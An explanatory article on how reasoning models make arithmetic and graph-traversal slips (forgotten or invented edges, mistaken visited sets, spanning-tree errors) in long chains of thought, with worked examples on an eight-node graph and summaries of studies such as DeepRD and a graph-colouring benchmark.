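# Arithmetic and graph-traversal errors in the long chains of thought of reasoning models, and how they are detected

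## Breadth-first search, spanning trees and written-out reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Much of that chain is routine work, such as adding a column of numbers or going through a network node by node, and the model writes down each step. Most steps are right, but occasionally one is wrong. For example, a sum may be ten too low, or the model may leave out a connection that the question lists. The mistaken sentence reads like the ones around it, and in a long computation one such error can make the result wrong. Researchers study these errors largely on textbook algorithms, where they can check each step, and they have developed several ways of finding the first error in a chain.

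### Reasoning models and their traces

The chain of thought began as a prompting technique. According to *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), a few worked examples in the prompt were enough to make ordinary language models write out intermediate steps, and their results in mathematics and logic improved. Reasoning models came from a later training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. Early reasoning models included OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1.

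A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one after another. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) gives the probability of a chain of $L$ tokens as a product:

$$p(c_1,\dots,c_L)=\prod_{l=1}^{L} p(c_l \mid c_1,\dots,c_{l-1})$$

Each token depends on the question and on everything the model has written so far, so a false statement becomes part of the input for the next one. The model can correct the statement later but cannot delete it. The same paper points to two weaknesses of this arrangement. A single model has to both plan and carry out the plan. The reward also comes only at the end, after thousands of tokens, so a wrong answer provides little information during training about which step was at fault.

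A trace is the whole chain of thought from one attempt at a problem. A step is one unit of a trace, such as a sentence, a paragraph or one operation of an algorithm, and researchers choose which unit to use. In *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) cut traces at blank lines and had a second language model merge the pieces into longer sections. For another analysis, they cut the traces at words such as "wait", "but" and "so", where the model's next-token prediction tends to be uncertain. A prefix is a trace up to and including a given step, so finding where a trace went wrong means finding the shortest prefix that contains a false step.

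A trace may not be a complete record of how the model reached its answer. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* presents evidence that reasoning models sometimes leave their true reasoning out of the written chain. So a false step in a trace is an error in the text, and the model's internal computation may not have contained the same mistake.

### A graph as a list of edges

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. Two nodes joined by an edge are neighbours. Edges run one way in a directed graph and both ways in an undirected graph. They may carry weights, which stand for lengths or costs.

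A language model usually receives a graph as text, and the simplest form is an edge list. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) prompted models with pairs such as (2, 3), (4, 1), (3, 6) and asked for a path between two nodes. Zhang and colleagues used names from real networks, so a weighted edge might join two streets in Sydney.

Here is a small undirected graph on the nodes A to H, with a weight after each edge:

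A-B 4, A-C 2, B-C 3, B-D 5, C-E 6, D-E 1, D-F 7, E-G 8, F-H 2

The list does not group edges by node, so finding D's neighbours means checking both ends of all nine edges to pick out B-D, D-E and D-F. A program would normally start by building adjacency lists, which store each node's neighbours together. Each undirected edge then appears twice, once under each end, so the nine edges give eighteen entries.

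### Breadth-first search

Breadth-first search visits nodes in order of their distance from a start node, measured as the smallest number of edges on any path, ignoring edge weights. *Breadth-First Search*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Demaine, Ku and Solomon, builds the search from levels. Level 0 holds only the start node. To compute level *i*, the algorithm looks at the neighbours of every node in level *i* − 1 and adds those that have not yet appeared in any level. It stops when a level is empty. The proof of correctness is by induction. It shows that each level is correct if all earlier levels are correct, so if a level is missing a node, the proof no longer guarantees the levels after it.

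The same search can use a queue, in which the first node added is the first removed. In Sedgewick and Wayne's *Breadth-First Search Demo*, the algorithm removes the node at the front, adds its unmarked neighbours to the back, marks them, and repeats until the queue is empty. The marked nodes are the visited set. The queue holds the frontier, the nodes that the search has discovered but whose neighbours it has not yet examined. Starting from A, the search on the example graph runs as follows.

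| Node at the front | Its neighbours | New nodes | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | B, C | B, C |
| B | A, C, D | D | C, D |
| C | A, B, E | E | D, E |
| D | B, E, F | F | E, F |
| E | C, D, G | G | F, G |
| F | D, H | H | G, H |
| G | E | none | H |
| H | F | none | empty |

The levels are {A}, {B, C}, {D, E}, {F, G} and {H}. Checking G's neighbours finds no new nodes, but the search continues because H is still in the queue. It ends only when the queue is empty. Seven of the eighteen neighbour checks in the table find a new node, and the visited set prevents the other eleven from putting old nodes back in the queue. A program holds the queue and the visited set in memory, whereas a model that works through the search in prose has to restate them or recover them from what it has already written.

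### Two ways to build a minimum spanning tree

Sedgewick and Wayne (2025), in *Minimum Spanning Trees*, define a spanning tree as a connected part of a graph that includes every node and contains no cycle. A spanning tree on *n* nodes has *n* − 1 edges, and the minimum spanning tree is the one with the smallest total weight. The example graph has eight nodes and nine edges, so its minimum spanning tree has seven edges and omits two.

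Kruskal's algorithm goes through the edges from lightest to heaviest and keeps each one unless it would close a cycle. To test for a cycle, the algorithm tracks components, which are groups of nodes connected by the kept edges. Each node starts as its own component. An edge between two components merges them, while an edge within one component would close a cycle.

| Edge | Weight | Decision | Component that contains the edge | Running total |
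|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-E | 1 | keep | D, E | 1 |
| A-C | 2 | keep | A, C | 3 |
| F-H | 2 | keep | F, H | 5 |
| B-C | 3 | keep | A, B, C | 8 |
| A-B | 4 | reject | A, B, C | 8 |
| B-D | 5 | keep | A, B, C, D, E | 13 |
| C-E | 6 | reject | A, B, C, D, E | 13 |
| D-F | 7 | keep | A, B, C, D, E, F, H | 20 |
| E-G | 8 | keep | all eight | 28 |

Prim's algorithm grows a single tree from one node, at each step adding the lightest edge that has exactly one end in the tree. From A it adds A-C, B-C, B-D, D-E, D-F, F-H and E-G, with running totals of 2, 5, 10, 11, 18, 20 and 28. The resulting tree is the same as Kruskal's, but the order is different. D-E is Kruskal's first edge and Prim's fourth, because Prim's algorithm cannot use it until the tree has reached D or E.

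Both algorithms rest on what Sedgewick and Wayne call the cut property: for any division of the nodes into two groups, the lightest edge between the groups belongs to the minimum spanning tree. This assumes that no two edges weigh the same, but A-C and F-H both weigh 2. In his textbook chapter, also titled *Minimum Spanning Trees*, Jeff Erickson proves that distinct weights guarantee a single minimum tree and notes that a graph with repeated weights can still have only one. The example has only one because A-B is the heaviest edge of the cycle A-B-C and C-E is the heaviest edge of the cycle B-C-E-D, so no minimum tree can contain either, and the seven remaining edges are the only solution.

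### Execution slips, wrong plans and misread questions

An execution slip is an error in carrying out a correctly chosen procedure. Suppose a model searches the example graph from A, reaches D, and lists its neighbours as B and E, leaving out F. F never enters the queue, so neither does H, and both nodes appear unreachable when the search ends. Every later step still follows the rules of breadth-first search. Rameshkumar and colleagues read R1's traces by hand and found this pattern, in which the steps after a missed edge were consistent with one another.

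A model with a wrong plan can carry out every step correctly. Asked for the minimum spanning tree, it might run breadth-first search from A and keep the edge by which it discovered each node. That gives A-B, A-C, B-D, C-E, D-F, E-G and F-H, which is a valid spanning tree with a total weight of 34, but breadth-first search is the wrong procedure for finding a minimum spanning tree. A model can also misread the question. One of the tasks that Zhang and colleagues set is to count the nodes within a given number of edges of a start node. For two edges from A, the answer is four (B, C, D and E). A model that takes the question to mean exactly two edges away will answer two, even though its search is correct.

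The distinction matters for detection because a checker can point to the step where an execution slip occurred and say what it should have been. If the plan is wrong, the error is in a choice near the beginning, and checking the later steps one by one may not reveal it.

In the models of 2025, execution errors were much more common than errors in choosing the algorithm. Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini label the errors in traces that ended in a wrong answer. For Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, execution errors made up 35.3% of the labels on search tasks and 48.6% on greedy tasks such as spanning trees, while errors in choosing the algorithm made up 5.5% and 5.7%. The exact shares deserve some caution, because three postgraduates checked only a subset of the labels and the categories overlap. For example, a trace that skips an edge could count as an execution error (a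 missing element) or as a memory error, which Zhang and colleagues classify separately. Also, 37.7% of the labels on search tasks were for redundancy, which is not a false step.

A second experiment in the same paper is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on anyone's labels. Zhang and colleagues told three models to write a program for the task and run it. On spanning trees with 121 to 160 nodes, none of the three had solved any problem in prose, in four or eight attempts at each. With code, Qwen3-32B solved 88% of the problems in at least one attempt, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92% and GPT-5 mini all of them. Models that can write a working program for the task evidently know a suitable procedure, but these models failed to carry it out in prose.

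### Why researchers use these tasks

The claim that D's neighbours are B, E and F can be checked against the list, whereas readers can disagree about whether a step in most other reasoning is sound. Final answers are equally easy to check. Each is a whole number or the name of a node, so Zhang and colleagues could compare strings. This is less reliable for mathematical answers, because the same answer may be written as a fraction or a decimal.

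A search from A may take C before B, which changes the order of the queue but not the levels, so a fair check has to accept either order. A trace can also reach the right answer despite a wrong step. If it leaves out the edge C-E, it puts E at distance 3 from A instead of 2 but still finds H at distance 4, through B, D and F, so checking only the distance to H would miss the error.

Graph problems are also convenient because a short program can produce as many new graphs as an experiment needs, of any size, and a new graph cannot have been in the training data. Rameshkumar and colleagues tested R1 and o3-mini on the hard part of NLGraph, an older benchmark, where R1 found a correct path in 96% of cases and o3-mini in 99%. But those graphs have very short paths, despite having many nodes. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to determine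 the right first move, and calculated that the average lookahead in NLGraph's hard problems is at most about 1.8. They then generated graphs with lookaheads from 2 to 800, and the accuracy of both models fell abruptly to zero. These results are for 2025 models, and newer models will fail at different sizes, but the same generator can supply larger graphs.

Breadth-first search also allows a fair comparison because its number of operations grows only in proportion to the number of nodes and edges. Some puzzles need exponentially many moves, and a model may fail at them only because it runs out of room to write. In the graph experiments, R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their length limits, so a lack of room does not explain the collapse.

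### How to read an AUROC

Many methods for finding false steps give each step a suspicion score. The usual measure of such a detector is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that the detector scores a random false step above a random correct one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector reaches 1.

Suppose a detector gives three false steps the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four true steps the scores 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are twelve ways to pair a false step with a true one. The false step at 0.9 outscores all four true steps, and the false steps at 0.6 and 0.4 outscore three each. The false step therefore scores higher in ten of the twelve pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.83.

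The figure depends only on the ranking, not on how rare false steps are. With the alarm threshold at 0.5, this detector catches two of the three false steps and flags one of the four true ones. At the same rates, a trace with 200 true steps and one false step would produce about fifty false alarms, and the detector would have a one-in-three chance of missing the false step.

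## How breadth-first search goes wrong in a trace

In a written-out breadth-first search, the model repeatedly lists a node's neighbours, separates the new ones from those it has already found, and states at the end of each round which nodes are in the next level. Any of these statements can be false, and how much an error harms the search depends on which statement it is in.

### Forgotten edges

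A forgotten edge is one that the prompt lists and the model leaves out when it needs it. In the earlier example, a model searching the eight-node graph from A leaves F out when it lists D's neighbours. Level by level, its search compares with a correct one like this:

| Level | Correct search | Search that forgets D-F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A |
| 1 | B, C | B, C |
| 2 | D, E | D, E |
| 3 | F, G | G |
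| 4 | H | empty |

After D, the model looks up E and finds C, D and G. Only G is new, so it writes that level 3 is {G}. G's one neighbour is E, which the search has already visited, so level 4 looks empty. The search ends, and the model reports that A has no path to F or H. A reader who checks each step only against earlier ones will find no error after the list of D's neighbours. The edge F-H is still in the prompt and might have raised a doubt, but breadth-first search looks up F's edges only after finding F.

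Some edges matter much more than others. Forgetting B-C or D-E changes none of the distances from A, because each joins two nodes in the same level. Forgetting A-B, A-C, B-D or C-E leaves all eight nodes reachable but makes some distances one too large. Forgetting D-F, E-G or F-H cuts nodes off, because no other path leads to them. Of the nine possible omissions, two lead to a wrong answer about whether A has a path to H, and four lead to a wrong answer about the distance.

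A detour can also leave a contradiction in the trace. If the model forgets C-E while looking at C, it finds E one round late, through D, and puts it in level 3. When it looks up E's neighbours, it may well list C, which is in level 1. That contradicts the assigned levels, because neighbours can never be more than one level apart. Forgetting D-F produces no such contradiction, because the model never reaches F.

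### Invented edges

An invented edge is one that the model uses although the prompt does not list it. Suppose the model gives E's neighbours as C, D, G and H, when there is no edge E-H. H then enters level 3, one level early, and the model reports the three-edge path A, C, E, H, although the shortest real path to H has four edges.

An invented edge can make a distance too short or join separate parts of a graph, but it can never make a reachable node look unreachable. A forgotten edge can only make distances too long or make reachable nodes look unreachable. So if the rest of the search is sound, a false "no path" points to a forgotten edge, and a distance that is too short points to an invented one. An invented edge is also easier to catch if it ends up in the final path, because anyone can compare that path with the edge list, whereas an answer of "no path" gives nothing similar to check.

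### Confusing new nodes with visited ones

The model can read every edge correctly and still make a mistake about which nodes it has already found. At C, it might list the neighbours A, B and E and mistake B for a new node. B then joins the queue a second time and appears in level 2 as well as level 1. The search still reaches the right nodes, because all of B's neighbours have been found by the time B comes up again, but a count of the nodes will be wrong. If asked how many nodes lie within two edges of A, the model adds the two nodes in level 1 to the three in level 2 and answers five instead of four.

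The reverse mistake, treating an unvisited node as visited, does more harm. At D, the model lists B, E and F and then writes that it has already visited F, although F is in none of the levels so far. As with the forgotten edge, level 3 then contains only G, and the search misses both F and H. Comparing the trace with the prompt will not reveal this mistake, because the edge D-F is in both, so a checker has to keep its own record of which nodes the search has found.

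In *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found this confusion in about two thirds of the first errors made by models fine-tuned on a symbolic search task.

### False claims of completeness and mistaken empty levels

Leaving F out of D's neighbours is an omission that the model could still correct later. If it then writes that B and E are D's only neighbours, it has made a false claim of completeness, and nothing prompts it to look for more. It might make the same kind of claim at the end of a search, writing that it has covered every node when it missed the edge D-F and found only six of the eight.

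A mistaken empty level is a statement that the next level has no nodes when it has some. It may result from an earlier error. In the worked example, the statement that level 4 is empty is false, since H belongs there, but it follows correctly from the levels the model had written down, and the first error is back at D. The statement can also be the first error itself. Suppose the model correctly lists level 3 as {F, G}, looks up G, finds only E, and writes that level 4 is empty without looking up F. Both traces end with the same false statement, and the search stops there, so there are no later rounds in which the model might reach H by another route.

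The model may go back and check its work, as models of 2025 often did, with little success. Zhang and colleagues studied traces from QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, and found that in most cases fewer than 30% of self-checks detected an earlier error. This figure somewhat understates how well the checks worked, because a check of a correct step counts as ineffective even though there is no error to find.

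Researchers classify these errors differently. *AlgBench* (2026) has separate labels for wrongly identified neighbours, edges missing from the model's reconstruction of the graph, and redundant visits. Zhang and colleagues group forgotten and invented edges together as graph memorisation errors, which made up more than 21% of the labels for Qwen3-32B's wrong answers on search tasks, so their figures don't show which of the two is more common. Two other studies from 2025 looked at this more closely, and at first their findings seem to disagree.

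### DeepRD and the sharp fall in accuracy

Rameshkumar and colleagues built the Deep Reasoning Dataset (DeepRD), which contains 2,220 problems and comes with the generator that made them. In the graph version, the model receives a shuffled list of directed edges and has to find a path from a start node to a goal.

Besides lookahead, the generator controls the number of branches, which are the edges out of the start node. In a graph with edges (2, 3), (4, 1), (3, 6), (5, 4) and (5, 3), where 5 is the start and 6 is the goal, there are two branches, to 4 and to 3. One round of search reaches both nodes but does not show which leads to the goal. A second round reaches 1, a dead end, and 6, the goal, so the lookahead is 2.

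To make a harder problem, the generator first builds a main path from start to goal whose length equals the desired lookahead. It then adds false branches from the same start, each about as long as the main path, so that the model cannot rule them out early. Next it adds more nodes and edges, with most nodes sparsely connected and a few serving as hubs, and undoes any addition that would lower the lookahead. Finally, it shuffles the node numbers and discards any graph that has more than one path from start to goal. A graph with two branches and a lookahead of 300 has at least 601 nodes.

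Each combination of lookahead and branch count (2, 4, 8 or 16) had ten problems. An answer counted as correct only if it gave a complete, valid path. A path always existed, so "no path" was always wrong.

The accuracy of R1 and o3-mini fell abruptly at lookaheads of around 100 to 200. The ordinary language models, DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, failed at smaller lookaheads. With more branches, all four models failed sooner. Rameshkumar and colleagues could afford to run the larger o3 only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, where it got 10% of the problems right with two branches and none with more.

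The tests also included chain graphs, in which every node leads to exactly one other, so the model only has to find the next edge in the list at each step. Accuracy held up much longer than with two branches, but it still dropped on long chains, which ran to 1,536 steps. When the edges were listed in path order, all the models were nearly perfect. The ordered version has the same graph and the same number of steps, so this is good evidence that much of the difficulty lies in finding the right edge in a shuffled list.

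The models tended to write less as lookahead increased, although the problems required more work. This is also consistent with forgotten edges cutting searches off, because a search that loses the right branch early has less left to explore.

DeepRD contains a second version of each problem, which turns the edges into sentences such as "If someone is movo, then they are retil" and asks only for the next step of a proof. On this version, R1 and o3 began to fail at lookaheads between 10 and 64. Their accuracy then settled at about one half with two branches and about one quarter with four, the same as guessing.

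How much this mattered in practice depended on the material. In a large knowledge graph drawn from Wikidata, 99% of node pairs had a lookahead of about 100 or less, so R1 could have handled most of them. But in a large collection of mathematical proofs, where Rameshkumar and colleagues used the number of lines as a stand-in for lookahead, half the proofs were longer than 16 lines and a quarter were longer than 32. The models were already failing in that range on the proof version of the task.

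### Forty traces from DeepSeek-R1

Rameshkumar and colleagues read traces by hand only from R1, because OpenAI does not reveal those of o3 and o3-mini. They chose 20 traces that ended in "no path" and 20 that ended in an incorrect path, all on graphs with a lookahead of at least 300.

| Slip | "No path" answers (of 20) | Incorrect paths (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten edge at an intermediate node | 15 | 13 |
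| Forgotten edge at the start node | 5 | 3 |
| Invented edge at an intermediate node | 2 | 16 |

A trace can contain more than one slip, so the columns add up to more than 20.

In one trace, R1 considered an edge from node 860 to node 227, which was in the graph, and then wrote "(860, 227) is not listed". In another, it looked for edges out of the start node, 220, found one to 723, and wrote, "That's the only one with 220 as the start." It had forgotten a second edge from 220, the one that led to the goal, and so left that entire branch out of the search from the first step.

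Part of the large difference between the two columns follows from how the traces were chosen. An invented edge cannot make a reachable goal look unreachable, so a trace that ends in a false "no path" must have lost a connection. The counts of 15 and 5 add to 20, which suggests one lost edge, or one kind of lost edge, per trace. In the other column, the selection favors invented edges. Each graph has only one path from start to goal, so any other route given between them must use an edge that does not exist. Invented edges appeared in 16 of the 20 incorrect paths, which is close to what one could have predicted without reading the traces.

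The 13 is the more informative figure in that column, because it shows that even where R1 produced a path, it had usually also left out a real edge. In 11 of the 20 traces, R1 both missed an edge and gave a final path that went through the wrong branch using an edge that did not exist. A false branch does not lead to the goal, so a model that has lost the right branch can either report that there is no path or make up a connection. On this reading, forgotten edges caused most of the failures in both groups. However, forty traces from a single model are a small sample, and all of them come from problems far beyond the point where R1's accuracy had collapsed.

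An automatic count covered many more answers but looked only for invented edges in the models' output. In some settings more than half the answers contained at least one, though the rates were much lower for the reasoning models. On branching graphs the rate was high at small lookaheads, fell almost to zero at medium ones and rose again at the largest. Rameshkumar and colleagues attribute the decline to the models answering "no path" or giving an incomplete path more often. A low rate therefore doesn't mean that a model has become more accurate, because an answer with few edges has little room for invented ones.

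### Invented edges in graph colouring

Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, came to a different conclusion using a different task, graph colouring. The model has to give each node one of a fixed number of colours so that no two neighbours share a colour, or state that this is impossible. The task does not require breadth-first search, but it also depends on reading a list of edges correctly.

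The main set had 500 graphs, each with eight nodes and between 14 and 23 of the 28 possible edges. With the four available colours, 306 of the graphs could be coloured. Every problem came in two versions, one about a graph with numbered nodes and one about friends who do not want to wear the same colour of shirt to a party. The models included R1, o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and xAI's Grok 3 Mini Beta, and each was tested five times on each version of a problem. For nearly all of them, the most common error was answering that a colourable graph could not be coloured.

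An invented edge could produce this error, because each edge is a constraint and one extra constraint can rule out every colouring. Heyman and Zylberberg searched the traces (or, where a company hides these, the explanations in the answers) for edges that were not in the prompt. They used programs to pick out statements about edges, then reviewed the apparently false ones by hand. Since the programs missed some, the rates are roughly lower bounds. For each wrong answer of "impossible", they then checked whether it would have been right if the invented edges had been real.

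The search for invented edges linked them to 33 of R1's 39 errors on the numbered version and 15 of Gemini's 16 on the friends version. For Grok at its low effort setting, it linked them to only 17 of 143 errors on the numbered version, so most of that model's errors had some other cause or involved invented edges that the search missed.

When nodes were numbered from 0 to 7, models generally invented the edge 6-7 most often, and 5-6 was also common. In the friends version, whose names run alphabetically from Alice to Heather, the most commonly invented edge was the friendship between George and Heather. The random generator treated all nodes alike, so the graphs themselves had no bias toward these edges.

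Finding an invented edge in a trace does not prove that it caused the error, so Heyman and Zylberberg used this regularity to design a stronger test. They made 400 colourable graphs with 20 to 23 edges, and another 400 in which the edge 6-7 was absent and would have made colouring impossible if added. For almost all models and versions, error rates were higher on the first set than on the original colourable graphs, and higher still on the second. This comparison, which uses only final answers, is the best evidence in the study that the models were actually using an edge that didn't exist.

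Heyman and Zylberberg also gave o3-mini and Grok, both at high effort, larger graphs with 12 nodes and six colours. The most frequently invented edge was again the one between the last two nodes. Many traces with an invented edge still ended in the right answer, because the graph was impossible to colour anyway, the extra edge left a valid colouring possible, or the model corrected the mistake.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

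Forgotten edges caused most of the failures in the path-finding traces, while invented edges caused most of those in graph colouring. Both studies included R1, so the choice of models is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference. The tasks explain it better. When a graph has only one path to the goal, a model that forgets any edge on that path cannot find it, while an invented edge may lead to a part of the graph that doesn't affect the answer. In colouring, forgetting an edge only removes a constraint. If the graph is colourable, this causes an error only when the model gives both ends of the edge the same colour, and the model can still catch the mistake by checking the finished colouring against the edge list. An invented edge can lead the model to conclude that no colouring exists, which is harder to check.

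The two studies also differ in method. Heyman and Zylberberg did not look for forgotten edges, because it is harder to establish from a text that an edge is missing from the model's reasoning than that a false one is present. They consider forgotten edges much less common, on indirect evidence. Invalid colourings, which forgotten edges can cause, were rare, but this is weak evidence that the models seldom forgot an edge, because forgetting one so often does no harm in this task. Rameshkumar and colleagues looked for both kinds of error but selected their traces by outcome, which, as described above, partly determines what a reader will find. Neither study therefore measures how often a model forgets an edge, compared with how often it invents one, each time it consults the list.

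The graphs also differed greatly in density. In the colouring problems, edges joined at least half of all possible pairs of nodes, and more than four fifths in the densest graphs. In a DeepRD graph with hundreds of nodes, almost no pairs are joined. A model that is unsure whether two nodes are neighbours could reasonably guess that they are in a colouring problem, but that guess would usually be wrong in a large DeepRD graph. This might push models towards inventing edges in small dense graphs and forgetting them in large sparse ones, but neither study tested it.

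### Searches that give up too early

In *GraphWalk*, Ghandi, Mahyar and Klaiman (2026) describe a failure that lies between a forgotten edge and a false claim of completeness. They generated random graphs with meaningless labels and asked each model 12 types of question about each of ten graphs, for a total of 120 questions. Some questions concerned single nodes, and others required paths of several steps. In one condition, the prompt contained the whole graph. In the other, the model received only a description of the graph's structure and had to explore the graph with simple tools, one of which returned all the direct neighbours of a given node.

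Without the tools, models tended to check only a node's first few connections and abandon the search if the answer was not there, even when it was among that node's later connections. They also sometimes started from the wrong node, which made the rest of the search irrelevant. Ghandi and colleagues give no counts for these failures, but their results for OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, which worked without tools, are consistent with incomplete exploration. As the graphs grew, its results changed as follows:

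| Nodes | Correct answers (of 120) | Average recall | False items returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59 | 0.67 | 248 |
| 150 | 45 | 0.51 | 108 |
| 200 | 29 | 0.33 | 44 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.08 | 108 |

o4-mini's recall, the share of the correct items that it found, fell steeply as the graphs grew, while it gave fewer false items on all the larger graphs than on the smallest. So its answers got worse mainly because it left out correct items. The larger graphs also had more types of node and twice as many properties for each one, so the decline is not purely an effect of the number of nodes.

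With the tools, GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, dropped only from 35 correct answers to 32 over the same range. Its results appear to have stayed stable because a tool that returns every neighbour prevents the model from overlooking one in a long list. GPT-4.1 still failed on more than 70% of the questions, however. One recurring problem was that models gathered the right evidence and then gave the answer in the wrong format.

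The same study includes a small maze experiment in which the prompt contained the whole maze. Models without reasoning training often produced routes that passed through walls or jumped between non-adjacent cells, which amounts to inventing edges. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini solved all ten mazes, but the grids were only ten cells by ten, about the same size as the graphs on which o4-mini got half the questions wrong.

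### Newer models and longer lists

Models from 2025 had trouble with breadth-first search on graphs of ordinary size. Zhang and colleagues had models count the nodes within a given distance on graphs with 121 to 160 nodes. Judged by the majority answer over several attempts, Qwen3-32B solved 10% of the problems, GPT-5 mini 13% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 33%. With code, all three solved at least 96%.

Later tests use much longer lists of edges. GraphWalks, an OpenAI benchmark unrelated to the tool-use study of nearly the same name, gives a model such a list and asks which nodes a breadth-first search reaches at a certain depth. LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS <128k* lists a score of 94% for GPT-5.2 on inputs below 128,000 tokens. For longer inputs, LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* lists 80%, by Claude Mythos Preview, as the leading score in spring 2026.

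Zou and Tang (2026), in *Trace as State*, tested three other 2026 models on GraphWalks problems of about 256,000 tokens. On the first attempt, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview returned exactly the right set of nodes in 31.6% of cases, GLM-5.2 in 55.8% and Qwen 3.7 Max in 60.0%. They also report F1, which gives partial credit for sets that are partly right. GLM-5.2's average F1 was 70.7%, which implies an average of about 34% on the answers that were not exact. The corresponding average for DeepSeek was only about 7%. Forgetting a single edge late in a search would leave most of the set intact, so most of DeepSeek's failures must have been of another kind. Some may have been early errors that ruined everything after them, and others may have been missing or malformed answers, which Zou and Tang also scored as failures.

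The main experiment gave each model a second attempt, with the traces from five earlier attempts included in the prompt. DeepSeek's rate of exact answers rose to 41.8% when the traces came after the edge list, and to 58.8% when they came before it, so that the model read the list after its earlier work. Picking the best of the five original answers for each problem would have given only 50.0%. The second reading therefore produced some correct answers that none of the first five attempts had reached, which suggests that the models had overlooked information they were able to use. Qwen 3.7 Max and GLM-5.2 gained much less on this task, 3.8 and 7.6 percentage points respectively.

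In *GTBench* (2026), a benchmark of graph theory problems, GPT-5 chose the right algorithm but carried it out wrongly in 89% of its failures on algorithmic and structural questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 85% of its failures. Distances in breadth-first search were among the topics where failures were most concentrated. The mistakes also tended to recur. Claude reproduced 11 of 13 errors, and Meta's Llama 3.3 reproduced 15 of 16. Like the clustering of errors on the last nodes in graph colouring, this suggests that such slips are not purely random.

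*PetriBench* (2026) tests models on Petri nets, which represent a system as tokens that move between places according to fixed rules. One task is to list every arrangement of tokens the system can reach, which amounts to a breadth-first search of a graph that the model must build as it searches. A much larger share of the errors on this task than on the others involved counting, comparing or removing duplicates, the category that includes confusing new nodes with visited ones. In a task that required following the rules through a sequence of moves, most failures came from applying the rules wrongly. Across the benchmark, more reasoning effort reduced search failures but did little to reduce errors in applying the rules.

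## How spanning-tree construction goes wrong in a trace

If a model overlooks an edge while building a spanning tree, it usually takes a heavier one that connects the same two parts of the graph. The finished tree still has the right number of edges and reaches every node, but its total weight is slightly too high. The mistake tends to be harder to spot than in a breadth-first search, where overlooking an edge often means missing nodes as well.

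### Slips in Kruskal's algorithm

Kruskal's algorithm takes the edges in order of weight, so a trace normally begins by sorting them. Most small sorting errors don't change the resulting tree. In the eight-node example, the sorted list has nine edges, and only two of the eight possible swaps of consecutive edges change the tree. If A-B (weight 4) comes before B-C (3), or C-E (6) before B-D (5), the model accepts the heavier edge and then correctly rejects the lighter one. In either case, the tree's total weight is 29 instead of 28.

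Leaving an edge out of the list matters more often. Forgetting A-B or C-E changes nothing, because the minimum tree doesn't use them. Forgetting A-C, B-C, B-D or D-E produces a complete but heavier tree, with a total between 29 and 33. Forgetting D-F, E-G or F-H leaves the tree in two pieces, because no other edge joins them.

To test for cycles, the model has to keep track of its earlier decisions. When it reaches B-D, it has kept D-E, A-C, F-H and B-C, so the components are {A, B, C}, {D, E}, {F, H} and {G}. B-D joins the first two, so it belongs in the tree. Suppose the model instead writes that B and D are already connected and rejects the edge. The next edge, C-E, has a weight of 6 and joins the same two components, so the model accepts it. The components are now the same as in a correct run, and the model accepts D-F and E-G as usual. The result is a valid spanning tree with seven edges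 and a total weight of 29. Every later step is correct, and none contradicts the false rejection.

A model could easily make this mistake because B and D both appear in edges it has already kept. That would be a good reason to reject the edge in Prim's algorithm, which grows a single tree, but Kruskal's algorithm rejects an edge only if its two ends are in the same component.

The opposite mistake is to accept an edge that closes a cycle. It may begin a step earlier, when the model merges two components. After accepting B-D, the model should record the new component as A, B, C, D and E. If it leaves out E, then C-E looks like an edge to a new node, and the model accepts it. The first error is the incomplete component, but if the model never writes its components down, a reader can find only the wrongly accepted edge.

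### Slips in Prim's algorithm

Prim's algorithm doesn't require sorting the edges or tracking components, but at each step the model has to find every edge with exactly one end in the tree and choose the lightest. When a tree started from A contains A, B and C, the candidates are B-D and C-E. If the model overlooks B-D, it takes C-E and then D-E. B-D now has both ends in the tree, so the algorithm won't consider it later, and the total is again 29.

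Some omissions do not affect the final tree. With vertices A to E in the tree, the candidate edges are D-F (7) and E-G (8). A model that overlooks D-F takes E-G first, but it can still take D-F on the next step and end with the correct tree. Its claim that E-G was the lightest candidate is still false, so a checker that examines every step would flag the trace even though the answer is right.

A model that keeps a running list of candidate edges also has to remove edges from it. After the model adds A-C and B-C to the tree, A-B is still on the list unless the model has deleted it, and its weight of 4 is the lowest there. Adding A-B would close the cycle A-B-C.

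### What an edge count catches

A spanning tree on eight nodes has seven edges, so counting the edges is a quick check. It catches some of these errors and misses others, as these examples from Kruskal's algorithm show.

| Slip | Edges kept | Total | Does the count catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts C-E before B-D | 7 | 29 | no |
| Forgets B-C | 7 | 29 | no |
| Forgets D-F | 6 | 21 | yes |
| Wrongly rejects B-D | 7 | 29 | no |
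| Accepts A-B, then finishes the list | 8 | 32 | yes |
| Accepts A-B, then stops at seven edges | 7 | 24 | no |
| Leaves E out of the merged component, then stops at seven edges | 7 | 26 | no |
| Stops after six edges | 6 | 20 | yes |
| Adds the weights wrongly | 7 | any | no |

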